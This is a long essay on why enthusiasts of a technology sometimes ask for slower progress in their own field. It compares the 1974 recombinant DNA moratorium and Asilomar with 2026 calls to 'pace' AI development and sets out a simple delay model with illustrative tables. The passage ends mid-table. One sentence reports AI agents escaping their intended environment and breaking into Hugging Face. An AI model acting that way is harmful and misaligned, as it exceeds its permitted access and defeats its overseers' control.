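# Why technology enthusiasts sometimes prefer slower progress in their own field

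## What it means for an enthusiast to want slower progress

Scientists, engineers and company founders who expect a technology to do great good have sometimes asked for it to advance more slowly. In 1974, a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with spliced DNA. In 2026, people who build artificial intelligence asked for slower progress in their field. These requests differ from ordinary opposition to a technology because the people making them want it to succeed and usually gain if it succeeds soon.

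A recent example is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asked the AI industry, including Anthropic, to improve its models more slowly. He also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay means a year of deaths that faster work would have prevented. He asked for the delay anyway because he thinks AI is improving faster than people are learning to control it.

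### Who counts

An enthusiast expects large benefits from a technology and has a stake in it, such as a career, a company, or a reputation. The enthusiasts considered here also accept some loss from the delay, which is why their requests for slower progress deserve closer attention.

Amodei plainly expects benefits and has a stake, but the cost is harder to establish. In a follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is his own account of his company's choices, so it should count for less than a loss an outsider could measure.

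Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that slowing AI was once a campaign of sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres, until company co-founders and chief scientists took it up. Outside critics, such as someone who opposes a nearby data centre, may be entirely right about AI, but they don't count as enthusiasts because they would lose little if it arrived late. An enthusiast who asks for delay is arguing against their own interest, and may also have seen things that outsiders have not. This doesn't make the enthusiast correct, but it makes the request harder to dismiss as dislike of the technology.

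Scientists who quit a field are also a different case. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, in 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and had never looked forward to an Allied one as a benefit. Leaving was a one-time sacrifice. After that, he lost nothing if weapons work slowed, whereas someone who stays in a field and asks it to slow down keeps making sacrifices.

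Incumbents who want only their rivals slowed resemble enthusiasts who want slower progress. They expect benefits and have a stake in the field, but the slowdown would fall on someone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. A slowdown then could preserve the company's lead. A related suspicion concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, so a ban on open ones would hurt its competitors far more than Anthropic. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not signed an open letter about such models, and also that it denies ever having advocated a ban. The test is whether the slowdown applies to the person asking for it. A leader's proposal that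 binds only the firms behind it fails that test, however sincerely the leader believes in it.

The test has to be applied to each person, and signing a petition is not enough to meet it. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, in case the world needs them. By that evening seventy signers had left public comments, which akrolsmir (2026) copied out in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, took an enthusiast's position, thinking good outcomes the most likely but still wanting the ability to slow down collectively. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that there is "nothing to lose from collectively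 slowing down", so Bennett does not see delay as a sacrifice. Signing also required little of anyone, at least compared with stopping work, because the signers asked only for preparation and nobody had to slow anything that week.

### What "slowing down" can mean

The signers wanted different things. Grace Atwood of Anthropic explained that by slowing down she meant moving more of the industry's capabilities into safety research, not slowing the pace of research and development. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. People use "slowing down" for all of these proposals and others, which differ most in what work they would allow to continue.

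A *moratorium* is an agreed stop to a defined kind of work, usually until a date or until someone meets a condition. In their letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. Other work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources, could continue. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the law professor Hank Greely reserved the name "Asilomar", after the Californian site of the biologists' 1975 conference, for cases in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until they can meet to sort out the issues. He counted the US government's 2014 halt in funding for some virus research as only half an Asilomar, because officials had imposed it. Such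 a halt may be good policy, but it is weak evidence about what the researchers were willing to give up.

A *pause* is any temporary stop to some work, by one actor or many. It doesn't require an agreement or a stated condition for ending. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most capable models in the summer of 2026, after AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The rest of OpenAI's work could continue, as could all work at its competitors.

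*Pacing* means continuing to advance, but more slowly than one could, so that safeguards keep up. In Amodei's version, training continues, but companies take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm it. He has called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that choosing "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown" helped make the July statement possible to sign. But the softer term is harder to verify, because an outsider can in principle find out whether a laboratory ran a forbidden experiment, but can't tell whether a company is pacing itself without knowing how fast it could have gone.

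*Relinquishment* is giving up a line of research permanently. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 but kept its defensive research, including work on vaccines. For an enthusiast, this choice brings the greatest loss, because it gives up any benefits the abandoned research would have produced. Enthusiasts rarely propose it for a whole field. They tend to look for a narrow part that the rest of the field can do without.

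Two further measures do not restrict the research itself. *Secrecy* slows other people by keeping results from them. The physicist Leo Szilard, who patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Whoever holds the secret can continue working, and so can anyone who makes the same discovery independently. *Staged release* means releasing finished work in steps, with time between them to watch for harm. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing a small version in February and the full one in November. This delayed public access to the full model, but OpenAI continued its research and by mid-2020 had described a successor about a hundred times larger.

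*Differential technological development* means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued that banning a feasible technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, but that people can still affect how fast it is developed and what comes before it. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological warfare agents.

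This can become an argument for speeding up. Bostrom's own list of technologies to promote included superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it would help against other dangers and humanity would have to face its risks at some point anyway. The approach depends on judging correctly which technologies protect people. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, set out a similar approach, with low-emission energy as their model of a safer technology that people can deliberately develop sooner. They acknowledged that it requires foreseeing a technology's effects and being able to change its timing, and concluded that both are sometimes possible, which seems about right.

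### Whether it was wise, sincere, and kept

Arguments about a slowdown often mix up three questions: whether it was wise, whether the people who asked for it were sincere, and whether it held. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others, as the DNA moratorium of 1974 illustrates.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments appears to have held. The US National Library of Medicine, in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, describes it as universally observed, despite protests from many scientists. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, writes a little more cautiously that scientists abided by it as far as it is possible to know. That caution is reasonable, because an unpublished experiment would have left little trace.

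Obedience is not evidence of motive. Sundaram raises the possibility that the scientists acted first, and visibly, to head off stricter outside regulation. But the chief signatory, Paul Berg, had given up a tumour-virus experiment of his own two years before other scientists began planning the same type of work, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. That he made this sacrifice before asking others to do the same is decent evidence of his sincerity, though it leaves the other signers' motives open.

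Even perfect sincerity would not make the moratorium wise. The signers admitted that they were acting on potential risk, with little experimental data, and that some worthwhile experiments would suffer. Sundaram notes that the 1975 conference left biological warfare and gene therapy off its agenda. So a critic could accept that honest people made the request and that everyone complied, and still think they had picked the wrong dangers or that there was little danger to begin with. Wisdom is harder to judge than sincerity or compliance, because the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether the precaution prevented one or there was nothing to prevent. It is also fairer to judge the decision by what people knew at the time than by what they learned later, and the two standards can lead to different conclusions.

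The same confusion turns up in the argument over AI. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed the July statement, answered the charge that signers were hyping their products or seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to govern. He believed that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He is well placed to say so, but his answer addresses only the signers' sincerity. Karpf was prepared to grant, for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine, and still objected to letting him set the pace.

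### The cases

The recombinant DNA moratorium began in July 1974 and led to the Asilomar conference of February 1975, whose recommendations became the basis for safety rules.

In January 2012, influenza researchers paused experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. In October 2014, the US government halted funding for a wider set of gain-of-function studies, which may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

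Early nanotechnology differs from the other cases because its enthusiasts worried about machines that did not exist. From 1986, the engineer Eric Drexler promoted molecule-sized machinery while warning that self-copying versions could run out of control. Around 2000, his circle wrote safety guidelines for the technology.

In March 2015 a group of scientists, again including Berg, urged colleagues not to attempt gene edits that children would inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made such edits.

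In December 2024, biologists said that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which are organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules. Some of these biologists had themselves worked towards creating them.

In 2023, the frontier AI labs, which build the most capable models, began publishing promises to stop or slow down if their models became too dangerous. In 2026, many of their employees and some of their leaders asked for help in slowing the whole field.

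## The argument for delay, premise by premise

The enthusiasts in these cases feared different things, but they needed much the same argument to get from expecting great good of a technology to asking for it later. It has four premises:

1. Most of the benefit survives a delay.
2. Some of the possible harm is irreversible.
3. People will use the time gained to lower the risk.
4. The delay will not simply hand the field to someone less careful.

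All four premises have to hold, at least roughly. If the benefit is available only briefly, waiting forfeits it, and if people could repair any harm, they could go ahead and learn from their accidents. Delay only postpones the danger if nobody uses the time to reduce it, and it increases the danger if a more reckless group takes the lead. The argument isn't specific to AI, although most recent attempts to quantify it have been about AI.

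### A model of the best delay

Suppose a technology would be worth B if its makers released it today and nothing went wrong. There is a chance, p0, that the release causes a ruinous accident which destroys the whole benefit. Safety work reduces that chance by a steady proportion each year, so that after T years it is p(T) = p0 exp(−kT), where k is how fast safety work lowers the risk. Waiting also has a yearly cost, c, which is the share of the benefit that each year of delay loses. The expected value after a delay of T years is then

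V(T) = (1 − p(T)) × B × exp(−cT).

A longer wait raises the chance of success and shrinks what success is worth. The best delay ends when the two effects balance, which happens when

k p / (1 − p) = c.

The left side is the rate at which the chance of success is growing, and the right side is the rate at which the benefit is shrinking. If the left side is smaller than c on the first day, the best delay is zero.

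The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured k or p0 for any of these technologies. A k of 0.5 means the risk falls by about 39% a year.

| Starting risk p0 | Speed of safety work k | Yearly cost c | Best delay | Risk at release | Value: release now → best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1% | 3.3 years | 2% | 0.90B → 0.95B |
| 10% | 0.5 | 10% | none | 10% | 0.90B |
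| 10% | 0 | 1% | none | 10% | 0.90B |
| 10% | 0.25 | 1% | 3.8 years | 4% | 0.90B → 0.93B |
| 10% | 2 | 1% | 1.5 years | 0.5% | 0.90B → 0.98B |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1% | 11.8 years | 5% | 0.50B → 0.85B |

In the first row, waiting 3.3 years gives up about 3% of the benefit and raises the chance of keeping the rest from 90% to 98%. After that, so little risk remains that another year of safety work would lose more than it gains. Someone who accepts these numbers should therefore release the technology while it still has a 2% chance of causing ruin, which is uncomfortable to recommend. Binder (2021) built an earlier model of the same trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

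If each year of waiting reduces the value of success by 10%, the best delay is zero, because safety work at first improves the odds of success by only 5.6% a year. Two people who agree completely about the danger can therefore disagree about delay if one thinks waiting loses more.

When k is zero, the best delay is again zero, because the technology will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today and waiting only postpones the benefit. In this model, even a large risk justifies a delay only if the risk falls while people wait.

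Slower safety work sometimes calls for a shorter delay. At a yearly loss of 1%, no delay is worthwhile unless k is above 0.09. As safety work gets quicker beyond that point, the best delay rises to 3.8 years, then shortens because fast work is soon finished. People whose estimates of the speed of safety work differ by a factor of eight, as in the fourth and fifth rows, would still choose delays only a little over two years apart.

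### People who die waiting

Much of the disagreement about delay is really about c, and c depends on whose benefits count.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. Even a short delay would forgo many potential lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has around ten trillion stars, and if each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades loses a minute fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it.

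In terms of the model, his c is about a billionth. Even so, with the other numbers from the first row, the best delay is only about 35 years, because by then safety work has left almost nothing to remove. (This assumes that safety work continues to cut the risk by 39% every year for decades, which is optimistic.)

c is tiny because the calculation counts people who do not yet exist. Some of the people now alive die every day. Bostrom wrote that someone who cares only about people now alive has to balance their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe that kills everyone.

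More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) worked out that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposed that superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

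The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, but an enthusiast who asks for a delay still wants a launch eventually. When Bostrom let the launch date vary, he got nearly the same formula as the one above. He set the yearly loss from waiting at a death rate of 2.5% and added in the years that people live while they wait. With a starting risk of 10% and a k of 0.5, the best delay is about a year and a half. In most of the cases he tried, the best delay was zero or a few years. He also tested assumptions that make people more cautious, such as valuing the thousandth extra year of life less than the first. These made the delays longer but didn't change the overall pattern.

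His 2.5% is probably too high for a short delay. A constant annual death rate of 2.5% would give people an average of 40 more years, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population each year, close to the 1% in the first row of the table. At present rates, around 200 million people would die during a delay of 3.3 years. Lowering the chance of universal death from 10% to 2% would save, on average, more than 600 million of the eight billion people alive. The delay would therefore save more lives on average even if the technology would have prevented all 200 million deaths from its first day. This result depends heavily on the 10% starting risk and on how quickly it falls. With a starting risk of 1%, the same calculation favours going ahead at once.

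Delay would still mean deaths, and they would fall unevenly. Bostrom pointed out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He also thought that even a 50-year wait might make sense if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence. An enthusiast who expects today's kind of AI to deliver many of the cures therefore has less reason to hurry towards a more powerful kind.

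In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent. One can fairly complain that the paper's calculation leaves out everybody not yet born, but Bostrom replied in the online discussion that he would not argue that this was the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. Perhaps more importantly, the calculation still leaves room for a delay even though it counts only existing people, who have the most to lose from waiting.

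### Waiting can be dangerous too

The figures so far are for an accident that destroys the entire benefit. If it would destroy only half, the best delay in the first row falls from 3.3 years to 1.9, and if it would destroy only a tenth, there should be no delay. The argument therefore depends on the harm being irreversible. Engineers made bridges and aircraft safer partly by studying the ones that failed, and they would have learned less by waiting a long time for perfect designs. Advocates of delay have to explain why their case is different, for example because nobody could recall an organism once it had spread.

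A more serious objection accepts that some harm is irreversible and points out that it can also happen while people wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued that faster technological progress can make humanity more likely to survive in the long run. In their simplest model, each level of technology, A, carries some yearly danger of a catastrophe that ends civilisation, δ(A). The chance of surviving depends on the total danger added up over time. Since progress passes through each level once, that total is

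∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA,

or, in words, the danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there.

Faster progress means less time at each level of technology. If humanity is in a dangerous period with safer technology beyond it, moving through it faster lowers the total risk. If no safer period lies ahead, a catastrophe will come eventually at any speed, so faster progress cannot make long-run survival less likely. Stopping permanently is the worst choice in this model, because staying forever at a level with any danger makes disaster certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave the example of a shock that returned the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

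They added wealth as a second reason. As people get richer, a little more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to pay more for safety. The yearly danger may therefore rise and later fall as technology advances, and faster growth makes it fall sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) described the same idea, from an earlier version of the work, as wanting to get rich quickly enough to "pivot hard to safety".

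This is a good argument against slowing all technology, but a much weaker one against slowing only a dangerous part, which is what enthusiasts usually ask for. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result covers only balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the danger speeds up together. They acknowledged that differential technological development may well lower the risk from pandemics more than changing the speed of all research would.

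The result also changes if the danger comes from developing a technology, as it would if the first superintelligence either killed everyone or didn't. Then speed may help, hurt or make no difference. If doing two risky experiments at once is more than twice as dangerous as doing one, perhaps because the same few people have to watch both, going faster raises the total danger.

Another assumption is that governments respond sensibly. In a forum discussion of the earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter quoted Carl Shulman's objection that the paper treats policy on these risks as though the whole world had made one rational decision. Rivals in an arms race do not decide that way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner listed this assumption among their caveats, but thought only a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

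One of their examples comes closest to the disagreement between the two sides. It assumes that safety measures improve over time, whatever happens to technology. Speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero, because the dangers arrive before the protections. So it matters greatly whether safety comes from better technology or from the passing of time. Vaccines and monitoring tools come from technology, while laws, treaties and public understanding mostly take years however good the technology is. AI safety seems to need both better technology and time. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". That means permanent stagnation is typically not the safest choice, but it doesn't show that any particular field is moving too slowly.

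### Whether the time would be used

In his November essay, Amodei argued that the risk of disaster from AI development depends on what developers and governments do, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If he is right, k is above zero, at least when people make the effort. In September he had also asked the industry to "make wise use of the time we gain". But effort may not be enough if the work needs something that the delay takes away.

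*AI pause will likely backfire* makes this objection, claiming that safety research done without access to powerful models has aged badly. One example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "assistance game" programme, begun in 2016, which the essay describes as mostly irrelevant to the methods that later dominated AI. On this view, a pause would leave researchers theorising about systems they did not have, and k would drop just when the argument for delay requires it to be high.

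Bostrom's 2026 paper includes a version of this objection. He assumed that safety work goes at a moderate pace until the powerful system exists, then very fast for some weeks or months while researchers examine it, then fairly fast for about a year, and more slowly after that. Under those assumptions, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, which he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The objection therefore counts most against early pauses. It counts less against pauses that apply only to building more powerful models, because researchers can keep studying the existing ones, which nobody fully understands.

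Others think the work will go much more slowly than Bostrom's scheme implies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to make a superintelligence share human aims. The last row of the table is closer to this view, though its numbers are not his. With even odds of ruin and risk falling by 18% a year, the best delay is almost 12 years. Anthropic's first concrete step was to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones, as Häggström (2026) complained in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Two weeks is not a serious attempt at either delay, although Anthropic called it only a small first step.

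#### Stored-up hardware

A pause might also make later progress too sudden. Suppose governments stop developers from training more powerful models for five years while chip makers continue to improve their chips. When the pause ends, developers can immediately use far more computing power. Capabilities might then jump "almost overnight", as *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* puts it, and the jump would be larger after a longer pause. Safety researchers would have little time to study each new generation of models, and the public would have little time to adapt. People in AI call the potential that builds up during a pause an overhang.

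*Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, sets out two conditions for such a jump. First, the restriction has to end suddenly, or developers have to find a way around it. Second, developers have to be able to catch up to where they would have been without it. Full catch-up seems unlikely, because developers learn how to train a very large model partly by training a somewhat smaller one first, and they fund larger models partly by selling current ones. A pause would interrupt both. Governments could also avoid a sudden end by gradually raising a limit on computing power.

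Precedents are scarce. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers were developing jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get those engines until after 1958, and in 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. The record then rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

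The search gives some reason to doubt that a pause normally leads to a jump. I would not conclude more from it, because few technologies depend on an input that improves as quickly as computer chips. AI Impacts also noted that AI developers are among the chip makers' main customers, so a pause in AI would probably slow progress in chips as well. Even if a jump did follow, the pause would not necessarily have been a mistake. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates the claim that a pause would do net harm from the claim that it would help less than people hope. The evidence for stored-up hardware mostly supports the second, weaker claim.

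### If somebody else goes ahead

The model has only one decision-maker, whereas a competitive field has several. If a careful developer with a 10% chance of causing ruin waits, and a rival with a 20% chance releases the technology immediately, the careful developer's restraint lowers the expected value from 0.90B to 0.80B. With the other numbers from the first row, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of such a release is below about a third.

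Amodei's stated reason for building AI at all is that holding back could leave it to authoritarian powers. Bostrom listed several other ways AI work could end up in worse hands. A pause could drive it underground or towards less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could move it from civilian laboratories to military ones.

One reply is that a developer with a year's lead can spend most of that year on safety and still finish first. Bostrom found such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimated that the leading AI developers were a few months ahead, far short of 3.3 years. A longer delay requires rivals to wait too. Lifland concluded this about the United States and China, and argued for an international agreement. Whether rivals can trust one another enough to wait is a problem in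 game theory, and the answer may differ between fields.

### Why expecting more can be a reason to wait

The size of the benefit, B, does not appear in the condition for the best delay. An enthusiast and a lukewarm observer who agree about the risk, the safety work and the share of the benefit lost by waiting should therefore choose the same date. But the enthusiast should care more about getting it right, because the gain from delay grows with B. In the first row, that gain is 0.05B. Organising a delay also involves negotiations, lost income and quarrels with colleagues, which don't grow in proportion to the benefit. The gain may not outweigh these burdens if B is small, but it almost certainly does if B includes the end of most disease.

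Trammell and Aschenbrenner reached a similar result for a different reason. In their model, expecting a more valuable future justifies stricter safety measures now, even before anyone has become richer, because there is more to protect. An enthusiast who expects the benefits to last for centuries also loses a smaller share of them by waiting a year.

An accident can destroy a technology's benefits without causing other large-scale damage if it leads the public to withdraw its consent and governments to ban the work. Someone who never expected much from the technology would lose little from a ban, but an enthusiast would lose nearly everything they had hoped for, and so should count such an accident as ruin. If including these accidents adds another ten percentage points to the starting risk, the best delay in the first row rises from 3.3 years to 4.6.

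Nuclear power suggests how long a loss of public confidence can last. According to AI Impacts, American reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety regulation made construction costs rise dramatically. Supporters still argue that more reasonable rules could make reactors ten times cheaper. The parallel is loose, because AI Impacts doesn't trace the change to any one accident. Still, a nuclear engineer in 1965 who expected cheap electricity had more to fear from a loss of public confidence than someone who was content with coal.

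High expectations can also make people impatient. In Bostrom's model, the better life would be after superintelligence, the earlier the best launch date, because the years before it seem poor by comparison. The effect levels off because an accident would destroy that better life too, and in some cases even the largest promised benefit would not justify an immediate launch. A delay could also become a permanent ban, which Bostrom counted among the ways a pause could go wrong, and the enthusiast would then lose the whole benefit. An enthusiast therefore has good reason to ask for a delay that covers only the dangerous work and has a stated condition for ending, as the molecular biologists did in 1974.

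## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the rules that followed it

The delay that biologists asked for in 1974 lasted a little over seven months. They then agreed on rules that let most of the work resume in safer laboratories, and officials loosened those rules as evidence came in. Scientists in other fields have treated the episode as a model ever since. It is unusually well documented, with records of what the biologists stopped, what they lost by stopping and who carried on.

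### An experiment with a tumour virus

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA with restriction enzymes, which bacteria make to chop up foreign DNA. One of them, EcoRI, leaves short loose ends that stick to any other DNA cut the same way, and another enzyme seals the join. The biologist then puts the new molecule into a bacterium. If the molecule includes a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their own chromosome, the bacterium's descendants carry copies too. A flask of bacteria can therefore copy a gene from a frog or a virus, and may also make the protein it encodes.

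Paul Berg's group at Stanford began before this easy method existed. Berg wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy it for study. In June 1971 she described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Donald Fredrickson, who later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, describes these events in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

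SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, Pollack feared that bacteria carrying the virus's genes could escape from the laboratory, settle in people and spread a cause of cancer. SV40 was not known to have harmed anyone. It had contaminated early polio vaccine, and the available information on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. That evidence concerned only the virus itself, though, because nobody had yet put its genes into a gut bacterium.

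*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg at first saw no real danger in putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. He asked other scientists about it and visited an NIH building dedicated to researchers who had died of diseases they caught at work. That autumn he postponed the experiment. In 1972 Mertz found that DNA cut with the enzyme EcoRI had ends that were very easy to join, and she used them to make SV40 hybrids that could in theory have multiplied inside bacteria. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had tried putting them into bacteria, she said she had destroyed them in a steriliser.

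If Mertz had not given up her experiment, she might have been the first person to clone a gene. Instead, Stanley Cohen, in another Stanford department, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), did it in 1973, using plasmids and no tumour virus. John Morrow, another student of Berg's, then joined them in putting frog DNA into *E. coli*. Berg learned of this only afterwards and was quite upset. His group's restraint had given others the lead, which is what opponents of delay predict. That restraint may also have made the rivals' work safer. Morrow had watched Mertz give up her experiment, and he picked frog DNA partly because it was less likely to alarm people.

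### The Berg letter

In June 1973 Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small scientific meeting in New Hampshire, that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to hold a discussion of the hazards. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and also voted to publish their request. The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee.

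Berg had his own reasons to act. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that scientists kept telephoning him for materials, and some described what he called "some kind of horror experiment". He asked whether they had thought about the risks and found they had not. In April 1974 he gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

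The result was *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, known as the Berg letter, which appeared that July. The two types of experiment that its signers wanted deferred were:

- Type 1: building plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to antibiotics that doctors used.
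- Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signers asked researchers only to weigh experiments with ordinary animal DNA carefully, because it often contains sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. They saw no harm in the simplest work, and Berg later told Discover magazine that putting *E. coli* genes back into *E. coli* was "an experiment you can do in your kitchen sink". The signers also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists who stopped work knew roughly when their colleagues would reconsider.

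Eleven people signed the letter, including David Baltimore, a virologist at MIT, and James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. Cohen and Boyer also signed, though neither had attended the April meeting. According to a journalist's account that Fredrickson repeats, Cohen worried that a group without any plasmid specialists would restrict his field unfairly, and he threatened to write his own letter. Berg then asked him to join. If the account is right, Cohen wanted a say in which experiments would be restricted, a less noble motive than fear of an epidemic. Still, he agreed to the moratorium even though he was among those with the most to gain from continuing the work.

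Some scientists held back their own research to comply with the moratorium. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped Type 1 experiments he had already begun, and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. Baltimore set aside polio studies that would have used the new technique. In France, the government's research agency applied the moratorium when it reviewed grants that summer.

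Some Europeans suspected that the moratorium was a trick. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann recalls hearing that the Americans were running a "closed shop", continuing to explore their own early results while the moratorium kept everyone else out. Weissmann did not vouch for the rumour. The moratorium applied to its signers as well as their rivals, but American laboratories already had the materials and the experience, so Europeans who had yet to begin could reasonably feel that they were giving up somewhat more.

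The moratorium was much easier to keep than a general halt would have been, because it was narrow and short, and because the field had only a few laboratories, whose leaders mostly knew one another.

### Four days at Asilomar

The promised meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 scientists came, some 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. A few lawyers and 16 reporters also attended. Nearly all the scientists were molecular biologists, and Berg had chosen the final list himself.

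Baltimore opened the conference by setting aside the genetic engineering of people and the military uses of the technique. The organisers had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, to speak about the risks of hybrid organisms. He proposed to talk about eugenics and about who should control research, and they didn't invite him. A group of radical scientists called Science for the People sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

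Even on the narrow question of safety, agreement was hard to reach. A working group on plasmids proposed a long, cautious set of restrictions that many listeners disliked. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in the six months since he had helped to start it. A session led by Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, produced the most useful idea, which was to use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. Several specialists stayed up that night and by morning had designed a safer bacterial virus on paper.

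*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and sorted experiments into four levels. The principle allowed researchers to resume work without first settling how dangerous it was.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
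|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
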